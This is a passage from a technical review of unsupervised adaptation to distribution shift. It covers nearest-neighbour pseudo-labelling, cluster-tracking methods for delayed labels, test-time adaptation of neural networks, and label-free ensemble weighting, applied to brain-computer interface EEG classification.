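With many features, the rule tends either to let the nearest point alone decide the label or to count all K neighbours almost equally. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. With two features, the squared distance between two random points averages 4, with a standard deviation of 4. With 200 features, it averages 400, with a standard deviation of 40. If the squared distances of two neighbours differ by one standard deviation, then at σ = 1 the closer one has about 7 times the weight of the other with two features, and about 485 million times with 200. Widening σ to 10 reduces the ratio with 200 features to about 1.2.

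Zhang and colleagues proved a bound that shows the same difficulty. It assumes covariate shift and a label probability that changes smoothly with the input. The error of an unweighted neighbour vote, beyond what the best possible classifier would make, is then with high probability at most of the order of

((1/K)^(1/4) + (K / (c·n))^(1/D))^(1+β).

Here n is the number of source examples, D is the number of features, and β is a constant that is larger when fewer inputs are ambiguous. The value c, between 0 and 1, measures how much of a small ball around each new input the source data cover. The first term falls as K rises, and the second reflects the distance to the K nearest neighbours. With K = 10, n = 10,000 and c = 1, the second term is 0.03 for two features, 0.50 for ten and 0.93 for a hundred. Halving this term for ten features takes 1,024 times as much data. The bound becomes useless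 as c approaches 0, so it gives no guarantee for inputs outside the region the source data cover.

Raza and colleagues used at least 20 features, two or more from each of ten frequency bands, and one of their datasets had 144 training trials per person. That is very little data for so many features, which may help explain why the rule did little better than guessing on brain signals when used alone as the classifier.

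**Class imbalance.** The share K_A / K depends on how common each class is in the pool. Suppose the pool contains 80 examples of A and 20 of B, and six of an input's ten neighbours are A. The rule chooses A with a share of 0.6. If the classes are equally common in the new stream, the rule should instead compare K_A / N_A with K_B / N_B, where N_A and N_B are the class totals in the pool. These are 6/80 and 4/20, which give B a normalised share of 0.73. This correction requires the class frequencies in the new stream, which are unknown without labels.

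Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Auxiliary Target Domain-Oriented Classifier*, make a similar correction. They square each predicted probability and divide the result by the class's total over all the new images before averaging over the neighbours. If the totals are 8 for class A and 2 for class B, a neighbour with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 contributes 0.36/8 = 0.045 to A and 0.16/2 = 0.08 to B. This stops a commonly predicted class from dominating the others, but it introduces errors if A really is four times as common as B.

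### When pseudo-labelled points join the pool

Once accepted inputs join the pool, later inputs have closer neighbours. Zhang and colleagues extend their bound to this case, with K_s neighbours from the source data and K_u from the new data. If p(y | x) has changed, each source neighbour adds to the error and each new neighbour reduces the source's share of the vote. The extended bound accounts for the benefit of closer neighbours but has no term for the error that wrong pseudo-labels add.

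A pseudo-label that barely passed the threshold also counts as much in the vote as a true label. Suppose five new inputs all take label A from the same labelled point. A sixth input nearby may then have five unanimous neighbours and a ratio of 1, although all five labels came from one original label. Pseudo-labels are not independent, so agreement among them is less reassuring than agreement among independent labels. Multiplying each vote by the confidence ratio with which its label entered the pool would help a little, but it would not make the votes independent.

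The way Raza and colleagues repeat this step can also preserve wrong labels. After every confirmed shift, their algorithm relabels all the test trials received so far, using a pool that already contains the trials it accepted earlier. Unless the program excludes it, an accepted trial's own copy counts as a neighbour at distance zero, with the maximum weight of 1. With σ = 1, suppose a trial wrongly received label A in the first round and now also has two correct B neighbours at distances 1 and 1.5. Their weights add up to 0.93, less than the copy's weight of 1, so the trial is labelled A again. Excluding a trial's own copy would be an easy correction.

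Nor do old examples ever leave this pool, which causes mistakes when the classes themselves move.

### Carrying labels forward with moving clusters

Methods built for extreme verification latency usually avoid this problem by comparing each batch mainly with the one before. They assume that each class forms one or a few clusters that move slowly enough to track. *Comparative Analysis of Extreme Verification Latency Learning Algorithms* (Umer and Polikar, 2020) describes and compares the main methods.

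COMPOSE starts with a labelled batch and uses it to label the next, unlabelled one. It then draws a tight outline around each class, shrinks the outline, and keeps only the points inside it. These central points become the labelled data for the following batch, on the reasoning that a cluster's centre is the part most likely to stay inside the same class when the cluster moves a little. Computing the outlines becomes very slow with many features, so a second version fits a mixture of bell curves to each class instead. A third, FAST COMPOSE, skips the selection and passes on every point with its new label.

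SCARGC collects a fixed number of new inputs, divides them into k clusters, and gives each cluster the label of the nearest cluster centre from the previous round. It then retrains its classifier on the newly labelled inputs. If two clusters move together along the line between them, the labels are correct only when the clusters move less than half the distance between their centres each round. The old and new clusters need not overlap. Umer and Polikar report that new points only need to be closer to their own class's old points than to any other class's, although COMPOSE's developers originally thought overlap was necessary.

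MClassification handles inputs one at a time. It stores many small labelled clusters and gives each new input the label of the nearest one. The input then joins that cluster and shifts its centre slightly, unless this would make the cluster's radius exceed a limit r. In that case, the input starts a new cluster with the same label. The limit controls the size of the clusters, but a distant input still receives a label. LEVEL_IW instead applies importance weighting, the classical remedy for covariate shift, between consecutive batches.

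Umer and Polikar ran seven versions of these methods on a benchmark of data streams, all synthetic except Keystroke. The table shows accuracy in per cent on three of the streams. 2CDT has two classes and 4CRE-V2 has four. The task in Keystroke is to identify people by their rhythm when typing a password. A lower average rank is better.

| Method | Average accuracy rank | 2CDT | 4CRE-V2 | Keystroke | Seconds on Keystroke |
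|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSE, outlines | 3.28 | 96.6 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 31,762 |
| COMPOSE, bell curves | 3.47 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 87.2 | 2.0 |
| FAST COMPOSE | 3.16 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 85.9 | 1.2 |
| SCARGC, nearest neighbour | 4.16 | 87.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 0.8 |
| SCARGC, support vector machine | 4.84 | 87.8 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 0.7 |
| MClassification | 4.50 | 95.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 6.6 |
| LEVEL_IW | 4.59 | 58.3 | 24.1 | 90.6 | 2.3 |

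Across the whole benchmark, no method was significantly more accurate than another. FAST COMPOSE had the best average rank and was the fastest overall, so carefully selecting central points seems to have helped little on these streams. LEVEL_IW's accuracy fell to the level of guessing on 4CRE-V2. Umer and Polikar explain that p(y | x) changes when drifting classes overlap heavily, whereas importance weighting assumes it stays fixed.

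The high scores depend on choosing the right number of clusters. On 4CRE-V2, SCARGC's accuracy was 91.5% with four clusters, 24.8% with three and 39.7% with five. For COMPOSE, the figures were 92.3%, 25.1% and 22.8%. On another stream, SCARGC's accuracy fell from 92.8% with five clusters to 2.2% with four. This is far worse than guessing, which suggests that clusters had been given one another's labels and kept them. An extra cluster did no harm on some streams, especially where the classes stayed apart. An engineer may be able to work out the initial number of clusters from a labelled first batch, but can't check whether that number still holds without later labels.

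MClassification does not require this choice, but its accuracy depends on its radius limit, r. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy on 2CDT from 95.2% to 55.8%. LEVEL_IW was the least sensitive to its main setting, although on the streams where it failed, it failed at every value tried.

Published scores for the same method can differ widely. Fahy and Yang compared their method, which moves the spheres with a genetic algorithm, with figures from earlier papers. In those figures, COMPOSE had an F1 score of only 0.19 on 4CRE-V2, compared with the 92.6% accuracy reported elsewhere. F1 is an average of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1. The difference in measure is unlikely to explain the gap, but a wrong number of clusters could. Fahy and Yang's method scored 0.33 on that stream. It did better than COMPOSE on UG-2C-3D (0.97 against 0.67) and worse on Keystroke (0.76 against 0.85).

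Two further real datasets show the effect of class imbalance. In the first, the task is to tell from daily weather readings, taken over fifty years, whether it rained. It did not rain on 69% of the days, and every method Umer and Polikar tried ended up predicting the same class for every day, which gave 69% accuracy. The second contains 5,412 traffic-camera images of busy and empty junctions. All the methods reached about 76% accuracy when the stream was divided into at most 18 batches. With 20 batches, half of the batches averaged 68% of one class and 32% of the other, and every method except MClassification became less accurate. The choice of batch size can therefore create imbalance within batches even when the whole dataset is balanced.

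Later methods loosen some of these requirements, and *AiGAS-dEVL* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. AMANDA keeps the points in the densest parts of each class. TRACE predicts where each cluster will move, which could allow larger steps if the movement is steady. SLAYER extends TRACE to streams in which the number of clusters changes. The method proposed in *AiGAS-dEVL* represents each cluster by a growing network of points that can follow the cluster's outline. Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues still consider adaptation feasible only when drift is gradual, because only gradual movement connects the new clusters to the old labels.

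### Neighbour votes in neural networks

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, before classifying it. Pictures of the same object tend to have similar features even when their pixels differ greatly, so neighbours found by comparing features are more informative than those found by comparing raw inputs. The network can also change its features during adaptation, which the rule for brain signals can't do.

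AdaNPC, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is the most similar to that rule. It stores the features and labels of the source images, labels each new image by a vote among the K most similar stored images, and adds the image and its predicted label to the store if the vote is confident enough. By default, the network doesn't change. AdaNPC's accuracy averaged 72.7% over five image benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for an ordinary frozen network. In a harder test, a network trained on upright digits was tested on digits at successively larger rotations, up to 75 degrees. At the last stage, AdaNPC's accuracy was more than 50% above the frozen model's, while two competing methods were at best slightly more accurate than the frozen model. The steady rotation suits neighbour labelling because each group of digits can be used to label the next.

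The stored neighbours also let people see how an error arose. In one case, the method classified a giraffe with low confidence because most of the similar stored images showed people or dogs in the same pose. A person could remove these images by hand. Storage is manageable. The features for the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, a standard collection, take up 2.44 GB, and classifying an image takes about 22 milliseconds.

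AdaContrast, introduced in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), adapts a classifier without the source images. It keeps a queue of recent target images, storing each one's features and the network's predicted probabilities. For a new image, it averages the probabilities of the nearest neighbours in the queue, without weighting them by distance, and takes the most probable class as the pseudo-label. It then trains the network to predict this label for a heavily distorted copy of the image, with no confidence threshold. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the stored features, so that they remain comparable from one batch to the next. The full method adds contrastive learning, which draws together the features of differently distorted copies of one image and pushes those of other images apart.

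One test moved a network from computer-generated pictures to photographs in 12 classes. The frozen network's average accuracy over the classes was 43.8%. Training it on its own predictions, renewed once per pass through the data, raised this to 55.0%. With neighbour votes and new pseudo-labels for every batch, it reached 86.5%. Because the second method also updated its labels more often, the 31.5-point difference is not due to the neighbours alone.

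The gain also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At ten times the original rate, the accuracy of the version with neighbour votes fell to 9.9%, close to the 8.3% expected from guessing. The training loss did not show this failure, because the network was fitting its wrong labels well. Adding contrastive learning restored accuracy to 84.3% at the high rate but changed it by less than one point at the original rate. All these figures come from repeated passes over the photographs. When AdaContrast processed each photograph only once, as in a real stream, its accuracy was 78.7%.

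TAST, the method in *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (Jang, Chung and Chung, 2022), leaves the original network unchanged and trains 20 small modules on top of it, each starting with random parameters. For every new image, the method finds one to eight similar images among the earlier test images. Each module labels each neighbour with the class whose average features are closest, then uses the average of these labels as its training target for the new image. The final prediction is the average of all the modules' predictions.

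On four benchmarks, TAST raised average accuracy by 2.17 percentage points for a small network and by 1.21 for a larger one. Little of this gain came directly from the neighbours, since a version without the modules was only 0.43 points better than T3A, an earlier method that compares the image itself with the class averages. Adding a single module lowered accuracy, and only adding several raised it. A single module is unreliable because its starting point is random, and averaging several reduces that effect.

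On blurred and noisy images, neighbour votes on fixed features help less than adjusting the network, probably because corruption shifts the features so that the nearest stored images no longer show the same kind of object. On corrupted images from 100 classes, TAST had an error rate of 60.7%, slightly worse than the frozen model's 60.4%. A variant that used the same kind of neighbour labels to adjust the network's normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network, reduced the error to 37.8%. On images with simulated zoom blur, AdaNPC reduced the error from 77.5% to 60.6%, but Tent, which adjusts normalisation layers and uses no neighbours, reduced it to 50.5%. However, adjusting the network can also reduce accuracy. On wildlife photographs from new locations, the TAST variant was less accurate than the frozen model, while TAST itself was more accurate.

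### Caches and label propagation for vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and text in the same feature space. They classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes, so they can begin without any labelled images. Methods such as Tip-Adapter and TDA add a cache of image features. Tip-Adapter fills its cache with a few labelled examples, and TDA uses test images that the model has classified with high confidence. A cached image with cosine similarity s to the new one contributes to its class in proportion to

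exp(−β(1 − s)).

When all feature vectors have length 1, the squared distance d² between two of them is 2(1 − s), so this expression equals the weight from the brain-signal rule, exp(−d²/2σ²), with σ² = 1/β. Unlike that rule, these methods add the cache's contribution to the scores from the class names without dividing by the total weight. If nothing in the cache resembles the new image, that contribution is close to zero and the scores from the class names determine the label. This avoids the false confidence in the example with distances 5, 5 and 6, as long as the original model is still reasonably accurate on the new images.

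Label propagation also uses the new images to label one another. It links each image to its nearest neighbours and, in the vision-language version, to the class names. Labels then spread along the links, weakening at each step, until the scores stop changing. An image far from every class name can receive its label through a chain of intermediate images, much as labels pass from batch to batch in a moving cluster. Because the unlabelled inputs help determine one another's labels, this method is closer to Vapnik's idea of transduction than a separate vote for each input is. It relies on the classes forming groups with few links between them, since a strong link between two groups lets labels spread from one into the other.

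## Adding classifiers and combining their votes

After relabelling some of the new inputs, Raza and colleagues train another classifier on the enlarged data and let it vote alongside the old one instead of discarding the old one. The old classifier learned only from true labels, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot have affected it. It also becomes useful again if earlier conditions return, for example when a user who was tired in the afternoon is rested the next morning. Classifiers that make different mistakes can also outvote one another's errors.

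How much the old classifier adds depends on the new one's training data. In the EEG algorithm, the new classifier also trains on all the earlier examples. If the labels never conflict and the model is flexible enough to fit everything, the new classifier works in both the old and new conditions, and the old one is nearly redundant. The old one matters more when similar inputs meant "left" on Monday and "right" on Thursday, or when the model is too simple to fit both days, because a single classifier then has to trade accuracy on one day for accuracy on the other.

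### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five classifiers each misclassify 30% of inputs in a two-class task, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong on the same input. The probability of this is

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163,

where the three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five wrong votes. Voting therefore reduces the error rate from 30% to about 16%. With 25 independent voters it would be about 2%. Five identical classifiers are always wrong together, so their error rate stays at 30%.

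The members of a self-training ensemble fall between these cases because they share most of their training data. If one classifier trains on 144 labelled trials and another trains on the same trials plus ten pseudo-labelled ones, more than 90% of the second classifier's examples were also used to train the first. Later members also train on the pseudo-labels that earlier members used.

Suppose that wrong pseudo-labels cause all five members to misclassify the same 20% of inputs, and that on the other 80% each member errs independently one time in eight. Each member's error rate is still 30%. The majority vote is wrong on all of the shared 20% but on only 1.6% of the remaining inputs, so its error rate is 21.3%. Adding more members that share these errors could not bring it below 20%.

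Voting increases error when the members are wrong more than half the time. For example, the majority vote of five independent classifiers with 60% error rates is wrong 68% of the time. Error rates can get this high after a large shift, when most members still reflect the old conditions.

### Weighting members by recent accuracy

When true labels keep arriving, an ensemble can reduce the voting weight of members that have become inaccurate. In dynamic weighted majority, an algorithm by Zico Kolter and Marcus Maloof, every member starts with a weight of 1. At intervals, the algorithm checks each member's prediction against the true label and, if it was wrong, multiplies the member's weight by a constant, typically 0.5. It then rescales the weights so that the highest is 1 and deletes any member whose weight is below a threshold. With a constant of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.01, a member is deleted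 after about seven more mistakes than the best member. If the weighted vote is wrong, the algorithm adds a new member. All members continue to learn from the labelled stream.

Learn++.NSE, by Ryan Elwell and Robi Polikar, trains one new classifier on each labelled batch and keeps the old ones. It tests every member on the newest batch and averages the member's errors over time, with more emphasis on recent batches. A member with an average error rate of ε then votes with weight

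log((1 − ε) / ε).

This weight is 2.2 for an error rate of 10%, 0.85 for 30% and zero for 50%. The algorithm counts any error rate above 50% as 50%, so a member that no longer suits the stream loses its vote but remains in the ensemble. If the stream returns to conditions that suit the member, its error rate falls and it regains its vote.

Neither algorithm can compute its weights without true labels, and dynamic weighted majority also needs them to decide when to add or delete a member. An engineer could instead compare each member's predictions with the ensemble's, but this measures agreement, not accuracy. Comparing members' predictions with pseudo-labels from nearest neighbours would unfairly favour the newest member, which was trained on those pseudo-labels.

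### Weighting members without labels

The simplest alternative to weighting votes by accuracy is to give every member an equal vote. This avoids relying on a bad estimate of accuracy, and it loses little if the members are about equally good. But a member that has become useless then counts as much as the best one.

The ensemble can also give more weight to members whose training inputs resemble the current ones. In 2013, Liyanage, Guan and colleagues did this for EEG by dividing the training data into clusters, training a classifier on each, and weighting the classifiers by the distance from the current trial to their clusters. However, if p(y | x) has changed but the inputs look the same, this weighting may favour the wrong member.

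Similarity is informative only if the members have distinct training data. Suppose the 144 original trials average 0 on some feature and ten new trials average 2. The combined 154 trials average 0.13, so a new trial at 2 is almost as far from the average of the new member's training data as from that of the old member's. A system that always retrains on everything could instead compare the current inputs with only the ten trials that led to the new member.

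Another substitute gives more weight to members that usually agree with the others, because a member that disagrees with all the rest is often inaccurate. Right after a shift, however, the newest member may be the only accurate one, and this method would give it the lowest weight.

### The spectral meta-learner

Parisi, Strino and colleagues showed in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2014) how to estimate classifiers' relative accuracy from the covariance of their predictions. They call the resulting weighted vote the spectral meta-learner.

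The idea is easiest to see with two equally common classes and classifiers that are equally accurate on both. Suppose also that, once the true label is fixed, the classifiers' errors are independent. Two classifiers with accuracies a and b then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If +1 and −1 stand for the two predicted classes, the covariance of the two classifiers' predictions is

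2·P(agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Each covariance is a product of two numbers, one for each classifier. With three classifiers, it is possible to solve for all three numbers. For example, classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% agree on 66%, 58% and 54% of inputs, depending on the pair. The covariances are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Someone who knows only these can calculate

0.32 · 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64 = (2a − 1)²

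for the classifier that appears in the first two pairs. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, if it is better than guessing.

With more classifiers, the method finds the list of numbers whose pairwise products best match all the covariances. This list is the principal eigenvector of a matrix, which is why the method is called "spectral", and its entries serve as voting weights. If one class is more common, the entries rank the classifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. Accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would produce the same covariances as 90%, 70% and 60%, so the method relies on the assumption that most of the classifiers are better than guessing.

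The independence assumption is harder to meet. It requires that, among inputs of one class, an error by one classifier does not make an error by another more likely. Classifiers trained on the same wrong pseudo-labels violate this assumption.

The same calculation gives the wrong accuracies when the classifier with 90% accuracy is combined with two identical copies of the one with 60% accuracy. The good classifier agrees with each copy on 58% of inputs, and the copies always agree with each other, so the covariances are 0.16, 0.16 and 1. The estimated accuracies are then 58% for the good classifier and 100% for the copies. The weighted vote follows the copies and is right only 60% of the time. Successive members of a self-training ensemble resemble these copies, and their shared errors can raise their weights.

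### T-TIME, an ensemble for brain signals

In *T-TIME*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply a version of this weighting to EEG so that a new user can operate a brain-computer interface without a calibration session. They train five small neural networks on labelled recordings from other people. The networks have the same design and training data but different random starting values and training batches. No networks are added to the ensemble later.

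The ensemble classifies each trial as soon as it arrives. From the eighth trial on, each network also updates itself after every trial, using the latest eight. The update objective has one term that rewards confident predictions and another that penalises assigning every trial to the same class.

For the first five trials, T-TIME's ensemble averages the networks' predicted probabilities. After that, it weights them with the spectral meta-learner, which uses the predictions on all trials so far. The original spectral meta-learner uses only the predicted classes, but T-TIME uses the probabilities. A network with more extreme probabilities has larger covariances, so it can get a larger weight without being more accurate.

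Li and colleagues initialise and update the networks separately, in keeping with the independence assumption. This helps, but networks trained on data from the same people and adapted to the same trials will probably still make many of the same errors.

They tested the method on three datasets, treating each person in turn as the new user. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the "Aligned" column, the system first rescales each person's signals to remove differences between people in average covariance across electrodes. It updates this rescaling as trials arrive, so even the frozen network in that column benefits from some unlabelled data.

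| Task and number of people | Frozen | Frozen, aligned | One adapting network | Five adapting networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right hand, 9 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 79.3 |
| Right hand or both feet, 14 | 54.5 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| Right hand or both feet, 12 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 77.8 | 78.2 |

Using five adapting networks instead of one raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points. On the first dataset, an equal vote by five networks with independent errors would have averaged about 86%, given how accurate a single network was for each person. The five networks actually averaged 79.3%, so they probably shared many of their errors. The comparison did not include an ensemble of five frozen networks, so it doesn't show whether voting helps as much without adaptation.

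The choice of weights also mattered. On the first dataset, averaging the probabilities always beat a simple majority vote and generally beat the spectral method applied to predicted classes. Applying the spectral method to probabilities was almost always best. When Li and colleagues removed half the examples of one class, the five networks still did better than a single network on all three datasets.

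Earlier adaptation remained useful in a person's next session. On the second dataset, networks that adapted to the first session and then stayed unchanged reached 80.9% in the next one, compared with 74.2% for networks that never adapted. Networks that kept adapting reached 81.6%. On the first dataset, however, networks that adapted only to the second session did slightly better (77.4%) than those that adapted to both (77.1%).

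### Growth and pruning

An ensemble that adds a classifier after every shift can be slow to adapt to a sudden change, because with equal votes the newest of k members has only 1/k of the total. If a change makes seven existing members wrong on the same inputs, and every member added afterwards is right, the ensemble needs eight new members before the majority is right. The EEG experiments had between five and six confirmed shifts over 144 trials. At that rate, adding eight members would take about 200 trials, which is longer than the whole test session.

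Giving recent members more weight speeds up the response to change but makes old members less useful. If each member has half the weight of the next newer one, the newest outweighs all the others combined. In a two-class vote, the ensemble then always follows its newest member, as if the system had replaced the old classifier. If each member instead has 0.8 times the weight of the next newer one, the newest member's share of the total weight falls toward 20% as members are added, and older members can still outvote it. Neither scheme restores an old member's weight when the conditions it was trained on return.

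Removing members limits the dilution and saves memory, but without labels it is hard to choose which ones to remove. Deleting the oldest first would remove the original classifier, which an engineer should probably exempt because it is the only one that never learned from a pseudo-label.

Deleting one of the two most similar members preserves variety and loses little, since near-copies contribute little to a vote. But the rule is based only on similarity, so it would tend to keep a member that has collapsed to predicting one class, which may differ more from the others than any useful member does.

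When conditions recur, selecting one suitable member can work better than letting all of them vote. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) introduced a test setting in which earlier conditions return repeatedly. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) uses a similar setting, with 20 passes through the same four kinds of image corruption. Testing whether a stored member is useful later requires a stream like these, because one that visits each condition only once never gives the member a chance to be reused on its own condition.

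### Storing adaptations instead of whole classifiers

Keeping many complete copies of a large neural network takes a lot of memory. Recent methods therefore store small sets of changed parameters, or combine stored versions into a single network. The experiments below mostly use ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of simulated damage, such as noise, blur and fog.

*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) maintains a set of models that specialise in different conditions. It groups incoming images by style (their general appearance rather than their content) and sends each image to the model for its group, adding a new model when a new group appears. Updates for fog therefore don't overwrite what another model has learned about noise. Vray and colleagues report that the variance of the parameters grows steadily over a long stream in some methods that adapt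 a single model.

In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ReservoirTTA on images that arrived one at a time. They combined it with SAR, which adapts a single network and skips inputs on which the network is uncertain. On ImageNet-C, the error rate was 55.8% for the frozen model, 46.1% for SAR alone and 42.5% for SAR with ReservoirTTA. On foggy images, the reservoir reduced SAR's error rate from 82.0% to 37.3%. A simpler method, which restores the original parameters at regular intervals, did better on ImageNet-C overall, with an error rate of 40.8%. On a second collection, of small corrupted images, its error rate was 15.5%, against 25.9% for ReservoirTTA. Each corruption occurred only once in these streams, so the reservoir could not reuse a model for a returning condition.

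**BEE** (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025, *Learn Faster and Remember More*) saves the network's adapted parameters every 30 batches. It compares the network's internal features with those of a slowly changing copy and treats a sudden rise in the difference as a sign of a shift. It then selects the saved versions whose predictions differ most from the current network's and averages their parameters with the current ones. The result is one network, so predictions take no longer than before. Averaging parameters works best when the versions are fairly similar, as successive versions of one network usually are.

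Yang and colleagues choose the most different versions because these may contain knowledge that the current network has lost. A version that has become very inaccurate would also differ greatly, so the same rule would give it a large weight.

In BEE's ImageNet-C test, the saved versions of the network contributed little. The frozen network's error was 82.0%. BEE reduced it to 58.3% without the saved versions, 57.9% with them, and 58.2% when it combined the current network with only the original one. Each corruption occurred once here too. The stream was too short to fill the store of 50 versions, so the test did not measure how the method performs when it has to discard some.

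*Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks* (Deng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for reuse. Quantized networks store their parameters with few bits to run on small devices, which makes the usual gradient calculation impractical. The paper's method instead processes each input twice, the second time with slightly perturbed parameters, and uses the change in the training loss to estimate how to update them.

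After a detected shift, it stores the difference between the adapted and original parameters as a vector Δ_j. The network's parameters are then

θ = θ₀ + Σ α_j Δ_j + θ_new,

where θ₀ contains the original parameters and θ_new is what the network is learning about the current condition. The weights α_j add up to 1, and the method learns them from the unlabelled inputs too. If a stored correction suits the current inputs, its weight can rise. When there are more than 32 vectors, the method deletes the older of the two most similar ones.

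Deng and colleagues ran through the 15 corruptions ten times. In the first round, accuracy was 59.7% both with and without the stored vectors. By the tenth, it was 62.8% with them, 60.2% without them, and 54.2% for the frozen network. The stored vectors therefore helped only after the corruptions began to repeat. On another network, raising the limit on stored vectors from 2 to 16 increased tenth-round accuracy from 33.5% to 34.9%, and raising it to 128 added only another 0.4 points.

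*Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a similar store of vectors, each containing 2,304 numbers. After a shift, the system saves the current vector and can retrieve an earlier one as its new starting point. It also deletes redundant vectors.

**Mixtures of experts.** An expert here is a small trainable module inside a larger network. Zhao, Ding and colleagues' *ExPaMoE* (2025) uses some experts for all conditions and groups others into branches for particular conditions. The method summarises each batch by its coarse patterns of light and dark and compares the summary with those of earlier conditions. It reuses the closest branch, or creates a new one if none is close enough.

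On ImageNet-C, the full method had an error rate of 40.4%, compared with 55.8% for the frozen network. Choosing branches at random gave 44.0%. Matching inputs to the right branch therefore accounted for only 3.6 points of the 15.4-point improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also ran three rounds through four other image collections. The method's advantage over the frozen network was 3.4 points in the first round, 3.6 in the second and 7.5 in the third. The growing advantage is consistent with useful reuse, but one collection contained the same images in every round, and improving on repeated images is easier than improving on new images from a familiar condition.

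A few labels make it easier to choose between stored corrections. *Recurrent Domain Incremental Adaptation of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Abeywickrama, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studied machines whose speed and load change and later return to earlier settings. For each new condition, the method learns a set of small corrections from labelled examples and then freezes them. A separate module controls how these corrections are mixed with the unmodified features, so the original classifier remains available. With labels for 5% of each new condition's training data, the average F1 score for diagnosing faulty bearings stayed above 0.95 over four conditions. A brain-computer interface could use this method only if its user repeated a short calibration for each new condition.

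### Memory and time

An ordinary ensemble of k equally large classifiers needs k times the memory of one, and k times the computation for each prediction. The newer methods have quite different costs:

| Method | What it stores | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-TIME | Five complete small networks | Five times that of one network | 34 to 61 ms per network for each update |
| ReservoirTTA | One specialised model per group of conditions | Grows with the number of models | 237 s, against 44 s for the frozen model and 163 s for SAR |
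| BEE | Up to 50 versions of the adapted layers | 729 MB more than similar methods without a store | 4.3 ms more per batch than those methods |
| Quantized networks | Up to 32 vectors | 207 MB, against 205 MB for the frozen model | Two passes per input instead of one |
| ExPaMoE | A branch of experts per condition | Grows with the number of conditions | Only one condition's branch runs at a time |

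The times for ReservoirTTA come from the ImageNet-C test by Doloriel and colleagues. In that test, the method adapted only 0.03% of the network's parameters, so each additional model would take about 0.1 MB if it stored only those. A vector in the 2026 store takes about 0.009 MB.

The computation is easily fast enough for EEG. T-TIME needs about 6 ms to align a trial and compute the weights, plus the time the networks take to make their predictions. Updating the five networks takes roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, even one after another on an ordinary processor, and can happen while the user performs the next trial, which lasts four or five seconds.

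## The full algorithm and its tests on brain signals

Raza and colleagues call their algorithm CSE-UAEL, short for covariate shift estimation-based unsupervised adaptive ensemble learning, and published the final description in a journal in 2019. It combines the two-stage detector, the weighted neighbour vote and a growing ensemble of linear discriminant classifiers. Each classifier computes the average of each class's training examples and a single spread shared by the classes, then draws a straight boundary between them. If it treats the classes as equally common, the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages.

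### From a confirmed shift to a new vote

Suppose a user has completed a training session of 144 labelled trials, and the algorithm has trained a first classifier, f₁, on them. In the next session, f₁ works alone until the detector confirms a shift, say at trial 40. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It collects all 40 test trials received so far, including those that f₁ has already classified.
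2. It compares each one with its nearest neighbours among the 144 labelled trials. Suppose the confidence ratio exceeds the threshold for 25 of them. Those 25 receive the winning label, and the algorithm rejects the other 15.
3. It adds the 25 trials to the training set, which now has 169 examples.
4. It trains a second classifier, f₂, on all 169 and adds it to the ensemble.
5. From trial 40 onwards, f₁ and f₂ classify together.

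At the next confirmed shift, the algorithm relabels these 40 trials along with the newer ones, so the 25 accepted ones may enter the training set again. The published listing joins old and new examples with a union sign, which could mean either a set union or appending, and Raza and colleagues don't specify which they used. In a set union, a trial that receives the same label twice appears once, and a trial that receives different labels appears as both "left" and "right". If the program appends the new examples instead, early trials count again at every update. In one of the experiments, which had 320 test trials and only 400 true labels, appending would add 1,760 pseudo-labelled entries to the training set if there were ten evenly spaced shifts and every trial were accepted.

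The voting rule is also ambiguous. The text describes a weighted majority vote, but the listing adds up the members' outputs without weights, and the paper gives no formula for them. This matters from the first update, because an unweighted vote between two yes-or-no outputs ends in a tie whenever f₁ and f₂ disagree. Adding up the classifiers' probabilities would avoid ties.

### The recordings

Both datasets come from BCI Competition IV, a 2008 contest whose recordings became standard test data. Each covers nine healthy people.

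In dataset 2A, participants imagined moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue during two sessions on separate days. Raza and colleagues kept only the left-hand and right-hand trials, 144 per session, and ten of the 22 scalp electrodes. They trained on the first session and tested on the second.

Dataset 2B has three electrodes, five sessions and only the two hand movements. The first three sessions provided 400 training trials, and the last two provided 320 test trials. Participants received no feedback in the first two sessions, but in the last three they watched a smiley face that responded to their performance. Most of the training trials, unlike the test trials, were therefore recorded without feedback.

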